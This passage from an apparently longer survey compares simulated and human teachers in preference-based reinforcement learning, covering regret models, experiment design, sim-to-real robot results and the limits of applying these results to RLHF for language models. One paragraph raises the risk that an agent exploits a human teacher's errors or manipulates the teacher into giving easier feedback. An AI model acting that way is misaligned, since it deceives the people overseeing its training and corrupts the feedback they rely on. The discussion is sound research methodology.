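These explanations call for different remedies. More feedback would help if the agents were exploiting the reward model, but it would not bring them closer to the suite's formula if people want something else. Showing the final agents to new judges, without saying who had taught each agent, would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

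### Whether the better method stays better

Metcalf and colleagues still defend synthetic labels for developing methods and for testing which of a method's components matter. Human and synthetic labels gave similar returns until the last round, and they expect conclusions drawn up to that point to hold with human labels. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues take a similar position in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. They want simulated feedback to remain a core part of evaluation because it is cheap and treats every method alike, but they consider it insufficient on its own.

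The crowd experiment supports this case only indirectly. Someone who develops methods mainly needs to know whether a method that beats another with a simulated teacher will also beat it with people. Metcalf and colleagues tested a single learning method, so they could compare teachers but not rankings of methods. The ranking from simulated tests would still hold if human labels lowered every method's return by a tenth, but it could change if they lowered one method's return by a tenth and another's by a third.

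Muslimani and Taylor compared two methods with both simulated and human teachers. Their method, SDP, starts training the reward model before any teacher answers a query. It collects 50,000 steps of random behaviour, labels every step with the lowest possible reward and trains the reward model on them. It also puts these steps into the agent's memory. Using a simulated teacher, they added SDP to four existing methods and tested them on nine tasks from the two suites. SDP significantly improved the final return or the speed of learning in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and never significantly hurt performance.

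Sixteen people then taught agents using PEBBLE, both alone and with SDP added. Seven taught a pendulum to swing up and balance, with 40 queries per run, and twelve taught a cart to swing up and balance a pole, with 48 queries per run. Three people did both tasks. On each task, PEBBLE with SDP was significantly better than PEBBLE alone in final return or in the area under the learning curve, which favours methods that learn early. On the cart task, SDP also did about as well with people as with the simulated teacher.

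This is encouraging, but both tasks are among the simplest in the Control Suite. The researchers chose them because agents can learn them from few answers, which kept the sessions short. A head start on recognising bad behaviour may also carry over from programs to people more easily than most improvements, since both give random flailing a low score. A method that exploits finer details of the simulated answers, such as their perfect consistency, would be less likely to carry over.

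The study is also too small to show that the method works equally well for everyone. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between groups of participants and take this as a good sign for users without expertise. But on the cart task, agents taught by people whose highest qualification was a high school diploma had an average area under the curve 43% lower than agents taught by people with degrees. Only three of the 16 participants were in the high school group, so the study could easily miss a real difference or produce one this large by chance.

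### People may judge decisions instead of adding up rewards

An oracle teacher makes the same assumption as the usual reward model, that a segment is better if its rewards have a higher sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often judge something else, namely how good the decisions in the segment were. They measure this by regret, the amount of future reward that an agent gives up by not acting in the best possible way. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest total reward that an agent can still collect from state $s$. If actions have predictable results, the regret of segment A is

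$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[R(A) + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $R(A)$ is the sum of rewards in the segment, as before. The regret is zero if every action was the best available.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In two segments, it starts five steps from the goal and takes two steps, walking away from the goal in one and towards it in the other.

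| | Walks away | Walks towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards in the segment | −2 | −2 |
| Best total from the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best total from the end | −7 | −3 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

The sums are equal, so the usual model predicts that a teacher will choose each segment 50% of the time. If regret replaces the sum in the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret counting as better, the probability of choosing the segment where the agent walks towards the goal is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example with the same two sums and a regret of 4 for the bad segment, and predicts that human readers will prefer the good one.

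The two models can also rank two clips in opposite orders. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. Another car steers to avoid a crash and only scrapes the wall. The second car loses points for the scrape, so the first has the higher sum. A similar case could arise on walker-walk if one clip shows a walker at full speed just starting to topple and another shows a walker getting up from the ground. The oracle picks the first clip, while a person who sees the fall coming may not.

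Knox and colleagues tested this on a grid world, where a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount for most moves. They taught people the rewards as amounts of money, let them drive the van, and then asked each person for 40 to 50 comparisons. They removed participants who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

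Regret predicted these answers better than summed reward did. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 with regret, 0.62 with summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people actually gave. The difference between the two models is modest, and both left much of what people chose unexplained.

The choice of model mattered more when answers were scarce. With sets of roughly 18 to 90 answers, reward functions learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving. If anything, the comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model led to worse driving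 than random actions.

Answers based on sums can also fail to show which decision is best, even when they are perfectly consistent. Suppose an agent can either take a safe action worth 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. Gambling is better on average if the prize is 11 points, and the safe action is better if it is 9. An oracle that compares outcomes by their sums prefers the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss in both cases, so no number of its answers would show which case the agent is in. A teacher who judges by regret would always prefer the decision that is better on average, even if it was a gamble that lost. The physics in the Control Suite and Meta-World has no such randomness, so this problem matters more for other tasks.

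It is uncertain how far the grid-world result carries over to the two suites. Their dense rewards give credit for progress at each step, so a segment with good decisions usually has a high sum as well. The models' predictions should differ mainly when a robot's prospects change quickly, as in falls, recoveries and failed grasps. Short clips may show the start of such an event but not its outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a third kind of model, which sums rewards but weights steps differently and lets a step's value depend on what came before. It might suit a teacher who cares about the rhythm of a gait.

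Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by bringing people's answers closer to a chosen model. Showing people each clip's regret or summed reward while they compared clips worked for both models, though in practice nobody would know these numbers. Teaching people to calculate the numbers also worked when the clips came from the task they had trained on. On a new task, training shifted their answers towards summed reward but not towards regret, perhaps because regret is harder to calculate and the session had tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect for some models and settings but not others.

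Getting people to follow a model did not always produce a better reward function. Training people to use regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than no training did, but training them to use summed reward gave comparatively poor results, even though their answers fitted that model better than before.

The instructions given to human teachers are part of the experiment because they can affect the results. The 2017 instructions told contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Following that instruction means ignoring where the robot is heading, and so answering more like an oracle. Without it, the gap between human and simulated teachers might have been wider.

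### Running a human test

The experimenter first has to decide what people should judge. To test how a method copes with human error, the experimenter can describe the benchmark's reward in words in the instructions, and the return is then a fair measure of performance. To test whether the method can learn what people want, they should name only the goal, such as "walk normally", and treat the return as a secondary measure. Either way, the report should print the instructions in full. Muslimani and Taylor do this, so readers can see that participants were told to rank a rapidly spinning pole below one that barely moved.

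Authors should not be the only teachers, because they know the method and want it to work. Paid workers bring other problems, which Kaufmann and colleagues list as fatigue, distraction, misunderstanding and "straightlining", where someone gives the same response whatever the clips show. In the research they review, higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work, and performance bonuses had mixed results. Clear guidelines generally helped. Muslimani and Taylor met participants in person, showed them examples of good and bad behaviour, answered questions and included a practice round. Repeating a few pairs later in the session, with left and right swapped, is an easy way to measure how consistent each person is.

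A different person or group should teach each run, so that the spread between runs includes differences between people. In the crowd experiment, all ten runs on a task used the same pool of labelled pairs, so their spread doesn't show how much a different crowd would have changed the result. If the test compares two methods, each person can teach one run with each, as in Muslimani and Taylor's study, so that an unusually careful teacher doesn't help only one method. Half of the participants should start with each method, since people get better with practice and worse with fatigue.

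The length and camera angle of the clips also need care. Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips people spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer clips the time per answer grew in proportion to clip length. They used the shortest clips for which the time was still proportional to length, about one to two seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an earlier case in which labellers could not judge depth in a flat video, so the learned reward missed the intended behaviour. Similarly, a Meta-World gripper hovering in front of a handle could look as if it were holding it, and a second camera angle would show the difference.

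People should be able to call a tie or say they can't tell. Researchers usually train on the ties and discard the "can't tell" answers. For a fair comparison, the simulated teacher should have the same options, which means using B-Pref's Equal and Skip teachers alongside the oracle.

Removing doubtful answers after collecting them can make agents perform worse. Metcalf and colleagues compared agents trained on the 100 first-round pairs on which people agreed most with agents trained on 100 random pairs. On walking, the normalized return was 0.56 with the high-agreement pairs and 0.87 with the random pairs. On standing, the returns were 0.55 and 0.66, and the high-agreement pairs did slightly better only on running. Excluding people because of their preferences can also bias the results. Knox and colleagues removed anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it, which is reasonable when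 participants have learned that hitting a sheep loses 50 points. On a task where people may legitimately disagree with the formula, such a rule would make them look more like the oracle than they are. Experimenters should set the exclusion rules before collecting answers and report how many people they removed.

After training, new judges should compare the agents without knowing which method or teacher produced them. They need to see whole episodes, or at least clips much longer than those used in training, with each agent randomly placed on the left or right. The comparison should also include agents trained by an oracle and agents trained on the true reward. If judges prefer an agent trained by a human teacher to one with a higher return, the reward formula doesn't match the judges' view of the task, and ranking the agents by return alone would have given the wrong order.

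The number of agents limits what such a comparison can establish, however many judges take part. A thousand votes on one pair of agents only show which of those two is better. With ten pairs, each from a separate run of the two methods, a method must win at least nine to pass the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided sign test, which counts only wins and losses (p = 0.02 for nine wins, 0.11 for eight).

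Testing with people costs less than its rarity suggests, at least for small experiments. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari agent needed about five hours of labelling, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and $25 of computing. But the cost also includes the time people spend on instructions, practice and waiting for the agent to train. With these included, Muslimani and Taylor's participants spent 60 to 90 minutes on a task with at most 96 queries for both methods together. That is about 40 seconds or more per answer, around ten times as long as the 2017 contractors took to answer.

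At that rate, ten people could teach one run of each method on the cart task in a total of 10 to 15 hours. The blind comparison would add less than two hours in total if 20 judges each spent half a minute on each of ten pairs of agents.

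## Carrying a claim from the simulator to real robots and other uses of human feedback

Even when people replace the scripted teacher, the robot is usually still simulated. Simulation makes the task easier for the agent and the experimenter, and a result that depends on this may not hold on a physical robot.

### What the simulator provides

| What the benchmark provides | What changes on a physical robot | Claim that becomes weaker |
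|---|---|---|
| Exact object positions | Cameras give noisy estimates, or only images | A few hundred labels are enough to learn the task |
| A fresh start for every episode | Someone has to put the objects back | Training takes little human effort |
| Harmless failures | A bad action can break things or hurt someone | The agent can begin with random exploration |
| The same physics in training and testing | Friction, delays and wear differ | The trained policy will work elsewhere |
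| A formula for the goal | A person has to judge the result | The agent does what people want |

Researchers who move to a physical arm often still give the robot some help in locating objects. Cao and colleagues tracked a cube with an ArUco marker, a printed pattern that a camera can locate precisely, and *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used such markers with doors and boxes. These robot tests include some measurement noise but leave out the harder problem of finding an unmarked object.

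Katkuri and colleagues point out that a simulator can easily restore the same starting state. On a physical robot, each exploratory attempt takes time, may need someone to step in, and can be dangerous while the policy is still poor. To make the method suit physical robots, they collected only one new attempt per training round. But they kept the unsupervised exploration at the start, which they acknowledge conflicts with that aim.

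Running and resetting a physical robot can take much more time than giving feedback. The arm in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) runs at 10 steps per second. At that rate, a million training steps take about 28 hours, and with 500-step episodes someone has to reset the scene 2,000 times. Answering 1,000 queries takes about an hour at the pace of the 2017 contractors. Halving the number of queries would be a notable result on Meta-World, but here it would save only about half an hour. Feedback efficiency matters more if the agent trains in simulation and only the finished policy runs on the robot.

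The benchmark's reward formula may also fail to capture the goal. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the proposed method earned the highest return on Meta-World's Door Open but had a relatively low success rate, which the paper attributes to an imprecise reward. Meta-World's success check revealed the mismatch. A physical door has no built-in check, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded for the arm that runs at 10 steps per second.

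### The same methods on a physical arm

Several preference-learning papers from 2025 and 2026 report results on both Meta-World and a physical robot, but few allow a direct comparison between the two. Most use different tasks on the robot or compare against only one or two other methods there.

Ni and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. Their method, SENIOR, asks the teacher about pairs of segments with clear and different movements, and encourages the agent to explore places that the teacher liked but the agent has rarely visited. They altered four Meta-World tasks to match their laboratory, retrained six methods in simulation, and ran each policy on a UR5 arm for 20 trials per task without further training. The table gives success rates in per cent, with simulated results first and real ones second.

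| Method | Door Open | Door Close | Box Open | Box Close | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENIOR | 100 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 90 | 100 / 60 | 98 / 84 |
| QPA | 100 / 30 | 100 / 95 | 90 / 35 | 80 / 35 | 93 / 49 |
| M-RUNE | 100 / 40 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 55 | 65 / 35 | 89 / 58 |
| RUNE | 100 / 40 | 100 / 65 | 80 / 40 | 60 / 30 | 85 / 44 |
| MRN | 95 / 55 | 95 / 80 | 85 / 35 | 60 / 30 | 84 / 50 |
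| PEBBLE | 95 / 50 | 95 / 45 | 80 / 30 | 50 / 10 | 80 / 34 |

SENIOR has the best average and PEBBLE the worst both in simulation and on the real robot, but the order in between changes. On the robot, QPA falls from second place to fourth and MRN rises from fifth to third. The simulated Box Open task was too easy to separate SENIOR, M-RUNE and QPA, which all reached 90%, but on the robot they reached 90%, 55% and 35% respectively.

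The new order in the middle is uncertain, because a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 points with 20 trials. Ni and colleagues also chose the best policy among all random seeds for each method, so the table shows each method's best run, and an average run may be much worse. On the original Door Open task, PEBBLE and QPA averaged only 60% over five simulated runs. That experiment used 1,000 scripted answers, but the paper gives no separate budget for the altered tasks.

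Ni and colleagues take SENIOR's lead as a sign that it handles noisy real-world input better. They could have tested this in the simulator by adding noise to the object positions.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* used real human labels and trained on recordings from a real robot. Its method, VOTP, uses a handful of labelled pairs to label thousands more by matching similar video clips. The researchers steered a Sawyer arm by keyboard to record 50 attempts per task, half of them successful. A person then compared five pairs of clips for lifting a banana and ten for opening a drawer. The simulated version of Drawer Open also used ten labels, but from a scripted teacher. The table gives success rates in per cent, with ten trials per task on the robot.

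| Method | Drawer Open, Meta-World | Drawer Open, robot | Lift Banana, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | not reported | 40 | 20 |
| Standard reward model | 36 | 50 | 50 |
| VOTP | 71 | 70 | 80 |

VOTP still beat the standard reward model on the real robot, but on the drawer task it succeeded in only two more of the ten attempts. The robot test left out LiRE, which had almost matched VOTP on the simulated drawer with 70%, so it doesn't show whether methods with close simulated scores keep their ranking on a real robot.

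Cao and colleagues trained policies for a Franka arm in PyBullet, a different simulator from the one Meta-World uses. A program supplied 50 labels every 5,000 steps, for a total of 1,500 by the last robot test on Reach and 8,000 on the harder Push and Pick-and-Reach tasks. In those tests, their method succeeded in 100% of attempts on Reach, 95% on Push and 95% on Pick-and-Reach, compared with 95%, 90% and 0% for PEBBLE. Their method had also learned faster than PEBBLE in simulation.

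The gap on Pick-and-Reach is probably large because Cao and colleagues' method starts from a rough reward for moving the gripper towards the object, and the hidden reward includes a term for the distance between them. PEBBLE had to learn that part from the labels. The paper describes five runs of 20 episodes each, but its published rates of 33.3% and 93.3% are possible with 60 episodes, not 100.

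Wang and colleagues used PrefO2O to train policies in simulation without human labels for the new task, then ran them on a Kinova arm. The arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and placed an object in a container in 6 of 10. With PEARL, an earlier method for transferring preferences between tasks, it succeeded in 2 and 1 trials, respectively. PrefO2O also outperformed PEARL in simulation, but both robot tasks came from Robosuite, another simulated suite, so the trials do not test whether the paper's Meta-World results carry over to a real robot.

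These four papers suggest that a method with a large lead in simulation often stays ahead on a real robot, but that a small lead is a poor predictor of which method will do better there. Even this may be too optimistic, because in all four papers the best method on the robot is the one the paper introduces. If a new method had failed on a robot, those results might never have been published.

### Tests between the benchmark and the robot

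An evaluator can remove some of the simulator's help without using a real robot, for example by giving the agent images instead of exact positions. This changed the ranking of Cao and colleagues' own variants. With exact positions on Meta-World, the variant whose rough reward came from a language model did best, and the one that used demonstrations did slightly worse. On two tasks with images, the variant with demonstrations did best. However, it also learned from 100 demonstrations instead of 50 and passed its trained image encoder on to the policy, so the switch to images may not explain the whole change. Images also take more computing time. In the VOTP experiments, the computing time needed to render clips limited the number of unlabelled pairs.

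Another option is to change how the scene looks. The VOTP paper altered the lighting, textures and background in two Meta-World tasks, and average success stayed between 74% and 82%, compared with 78% in the original scenes. However, it altered only the unlabelled clips, while the policy and the reward model used the simulator's exact state. The test therefore shows that VOTP can still match clips across different backgrounds, but it doesn't show that a robot could open the door in different light.

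Hwang and colleagues changed the scene to find out whether a reward model had learned the wrong feature. In their example, a person wants a robot to pick up the larger of two boxes. The larger box is red and the smaller one blue in every training comparison, so a reward model can fit all the answers by favouring red. They built such a test in the ManiSkill simulator and then swapped the colours. Under such changes, their method, which also uses the teacher's reasons, ordered up to 1.5 times as many pairs correctly as the baselines. A test with the original colours would miss the problem, and swapping them takes almost no effort.

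Testing on a second simulated suite can reveal weaknesses that don't show up on easy tasks. Removing PrefO2O's safeguards against unreliable generated labels made little difference on Drawer Close but more on Robosuite's cube stacking. Wang and colleagues also transferred preferences between the different robot arms of Meta-World and Robosuite. PrefO2O lost 5 to 15 percentage points compared with transfer within one suite, while the accuracy of PEARL's generated labels fell sharply. Comparing methods on the new tasks is harder because most earlier methods have no published results on them, so the evaluator has to rerun those methods.

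Changing the physics would be equally useful. B-Pref didn't include this, but an evaluator can train a policy as usual and then test it with heavier objects, different friction or slower motors. Running these tests separately from tests with noisy positions would show which problem causes a failure, whereas on a physical robot the two occur together. However, the simulator can only include changes the evaluator thinks of.

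Training on the robot itself removes most of the artificial help, but it requires many hours of a person's time. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a method, PACT, on five tasks, from pressing a button to assembly, with a person correcting the robot during training. PACT averaged 82.5% success after 63 minutes of training per task, and the person's interventions made up 32% of the robot's steps. An earlier method, HIL-SERL, averaged 58% after 81 minutes, with interventions in 47% of steps. Repeating this comparison with ten runs of each method on every task would take about 120 hours, and a person would have to be present the whole time.

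Fine-tuning a policy that already works reasonably well avoids the early random movements of an untrained one. The real-world experiments in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) combine such fine-tuning with newly collected preferences. Testing only finished policies, as Ni and colleagues did, takes even less robot time, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have learned on the robot.

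### The case against simulated feedback and the case for it

In their paper on working with real human feedback, Kaufmann and colleagues object that simulated tests use tasks that already have a reward, and these are not the tasks that most need human feedback. They also think such tests have led researchers to put much work into choosing queries and training on the answers, but little into how to collect good answers from people.

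Simulated answers also arrive faster than human ones, which take anywhere from seconds to minutes. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that learning algorithms should be able to cope with this delay. In the usual benchmark loop, training waits for the labels. On a physical robot, the experimenter must either let the robot stand idle or let it continue with an outdated reward model.

A high score with an oracle doesn't show whether an agent would exploit a human teacher's errors, because the oracle reads the reward from the simulator's exact state. A gripper that only seems to hold a handle may fool a person but not the oracle. An agent might also influence a human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, a risk that Kaufmann and colleagues mention in their survey.

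The survey refers readers to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper and colleagues, for a fuller discussion of these problems. Hwang and colleagues cite the same paper for the point that a comparison is ambiguous when several features matter to the task. This ambiguity arises whether the comparison comes from a person or a program. A simulator is a good place to study it because the experimenter knows which feature should have mattered, as with the coloured boxes.

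Even tests with people can depend on the benchmark's reward formula. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to answer 400 queries on Meta-World's Window Open, and displayed each segment's total reward above its clip. They intended the number only as a soft reference, but a volunteer who was unsure could choose the clip with the higher total, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method learns from unaided human judgement.

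The main defence of testing in simulation, which Kaufmann and colleagues share, is that it takes few resources and tests every method under the same conditions. In their main simulated experiment, Ni and colleagues ran seven methods on six tasks with five seeds each, for a total of 210 runs of a million steps each. At 10 steps per second, one physical arm would need about eight months of continuous operation, not counting the time to reset doors or replace broken parts. If every group instead used its own robot, objects and teachers, nobody could tell whether a better result came from the algorithm or from the laboratory.

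This is a strong argument for using simulation to discard weak methods and to find which parts of a method matter. The UR5 results support it somewhat, since PEBBLE was last both in simulation and on the robot. They give much less support for choosing between QPA and M-RUNE based on a difference of a few points in simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues' proposal to use both kinds of test fits this evidence better than relying on either alone.

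### Why these results say little about language models

Companies also train language models on human comparisons, usually under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey that researchers often cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as a founding work of RLHF, and the Bradley–Terry formula is common in both fields. Even so, a result on Walker or Drawer Open may not apply to chatbots, because the two settings differ in ways that matter for evaluation.

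On Walker-walk, the evaluator can score the trained agent with the same reward function that produced the labels. No comparable formula exists for a helpful answer or a good summary, so nobody can calculate a normalized return or build an oracle for language tasks. A method that looks efficient by those measures in the simulator therefore can't be scored the same way on language.

People also disagree more about text. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes almost no disagreement between annotators on Meta-World's Window Close, where the arm follows the same sequence of movements each time, but on Sweep Into they disagreed about episodes close to the threshold for success. For language tasks, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which hired workers agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summarisation. The researchers agreed with each other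 only 60% of the time on a small subset. The labellers picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement, and the figures are not directly comparable with agreement on pairs.

Disagreement about values also differs from the random errors of a simulated teacher. The Mistake teacher has one hidden reward, and more answers bring the reward model closer to it. Suppose instead that 60% of labellers prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. The Bradley–Terry model then fits a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of short answers, and training pushes the language model to give short answers to everyone. More labels would make that estimate more precise without helping the 40% who prefer detailed answers. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a study by Barnett and colleagues that learned better rewards by accounting for variation within and between labellers,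 which an oracle does not provide.

Text also changes the learning problem. A walking robot takes hundreds of actions, and the reward model has to learn which moments in a clip were good. The survey covers generative models separately, as a bandit problem in which the whole answer is one action and receives one rating. It also notes renewed interest in training the policy directly on preferences without a reward model, especially for language models. Techniques such as PEBBLE's relabelling of old experience would have no role in that approach, because there is no changing reward model to recalculate old rewards with.
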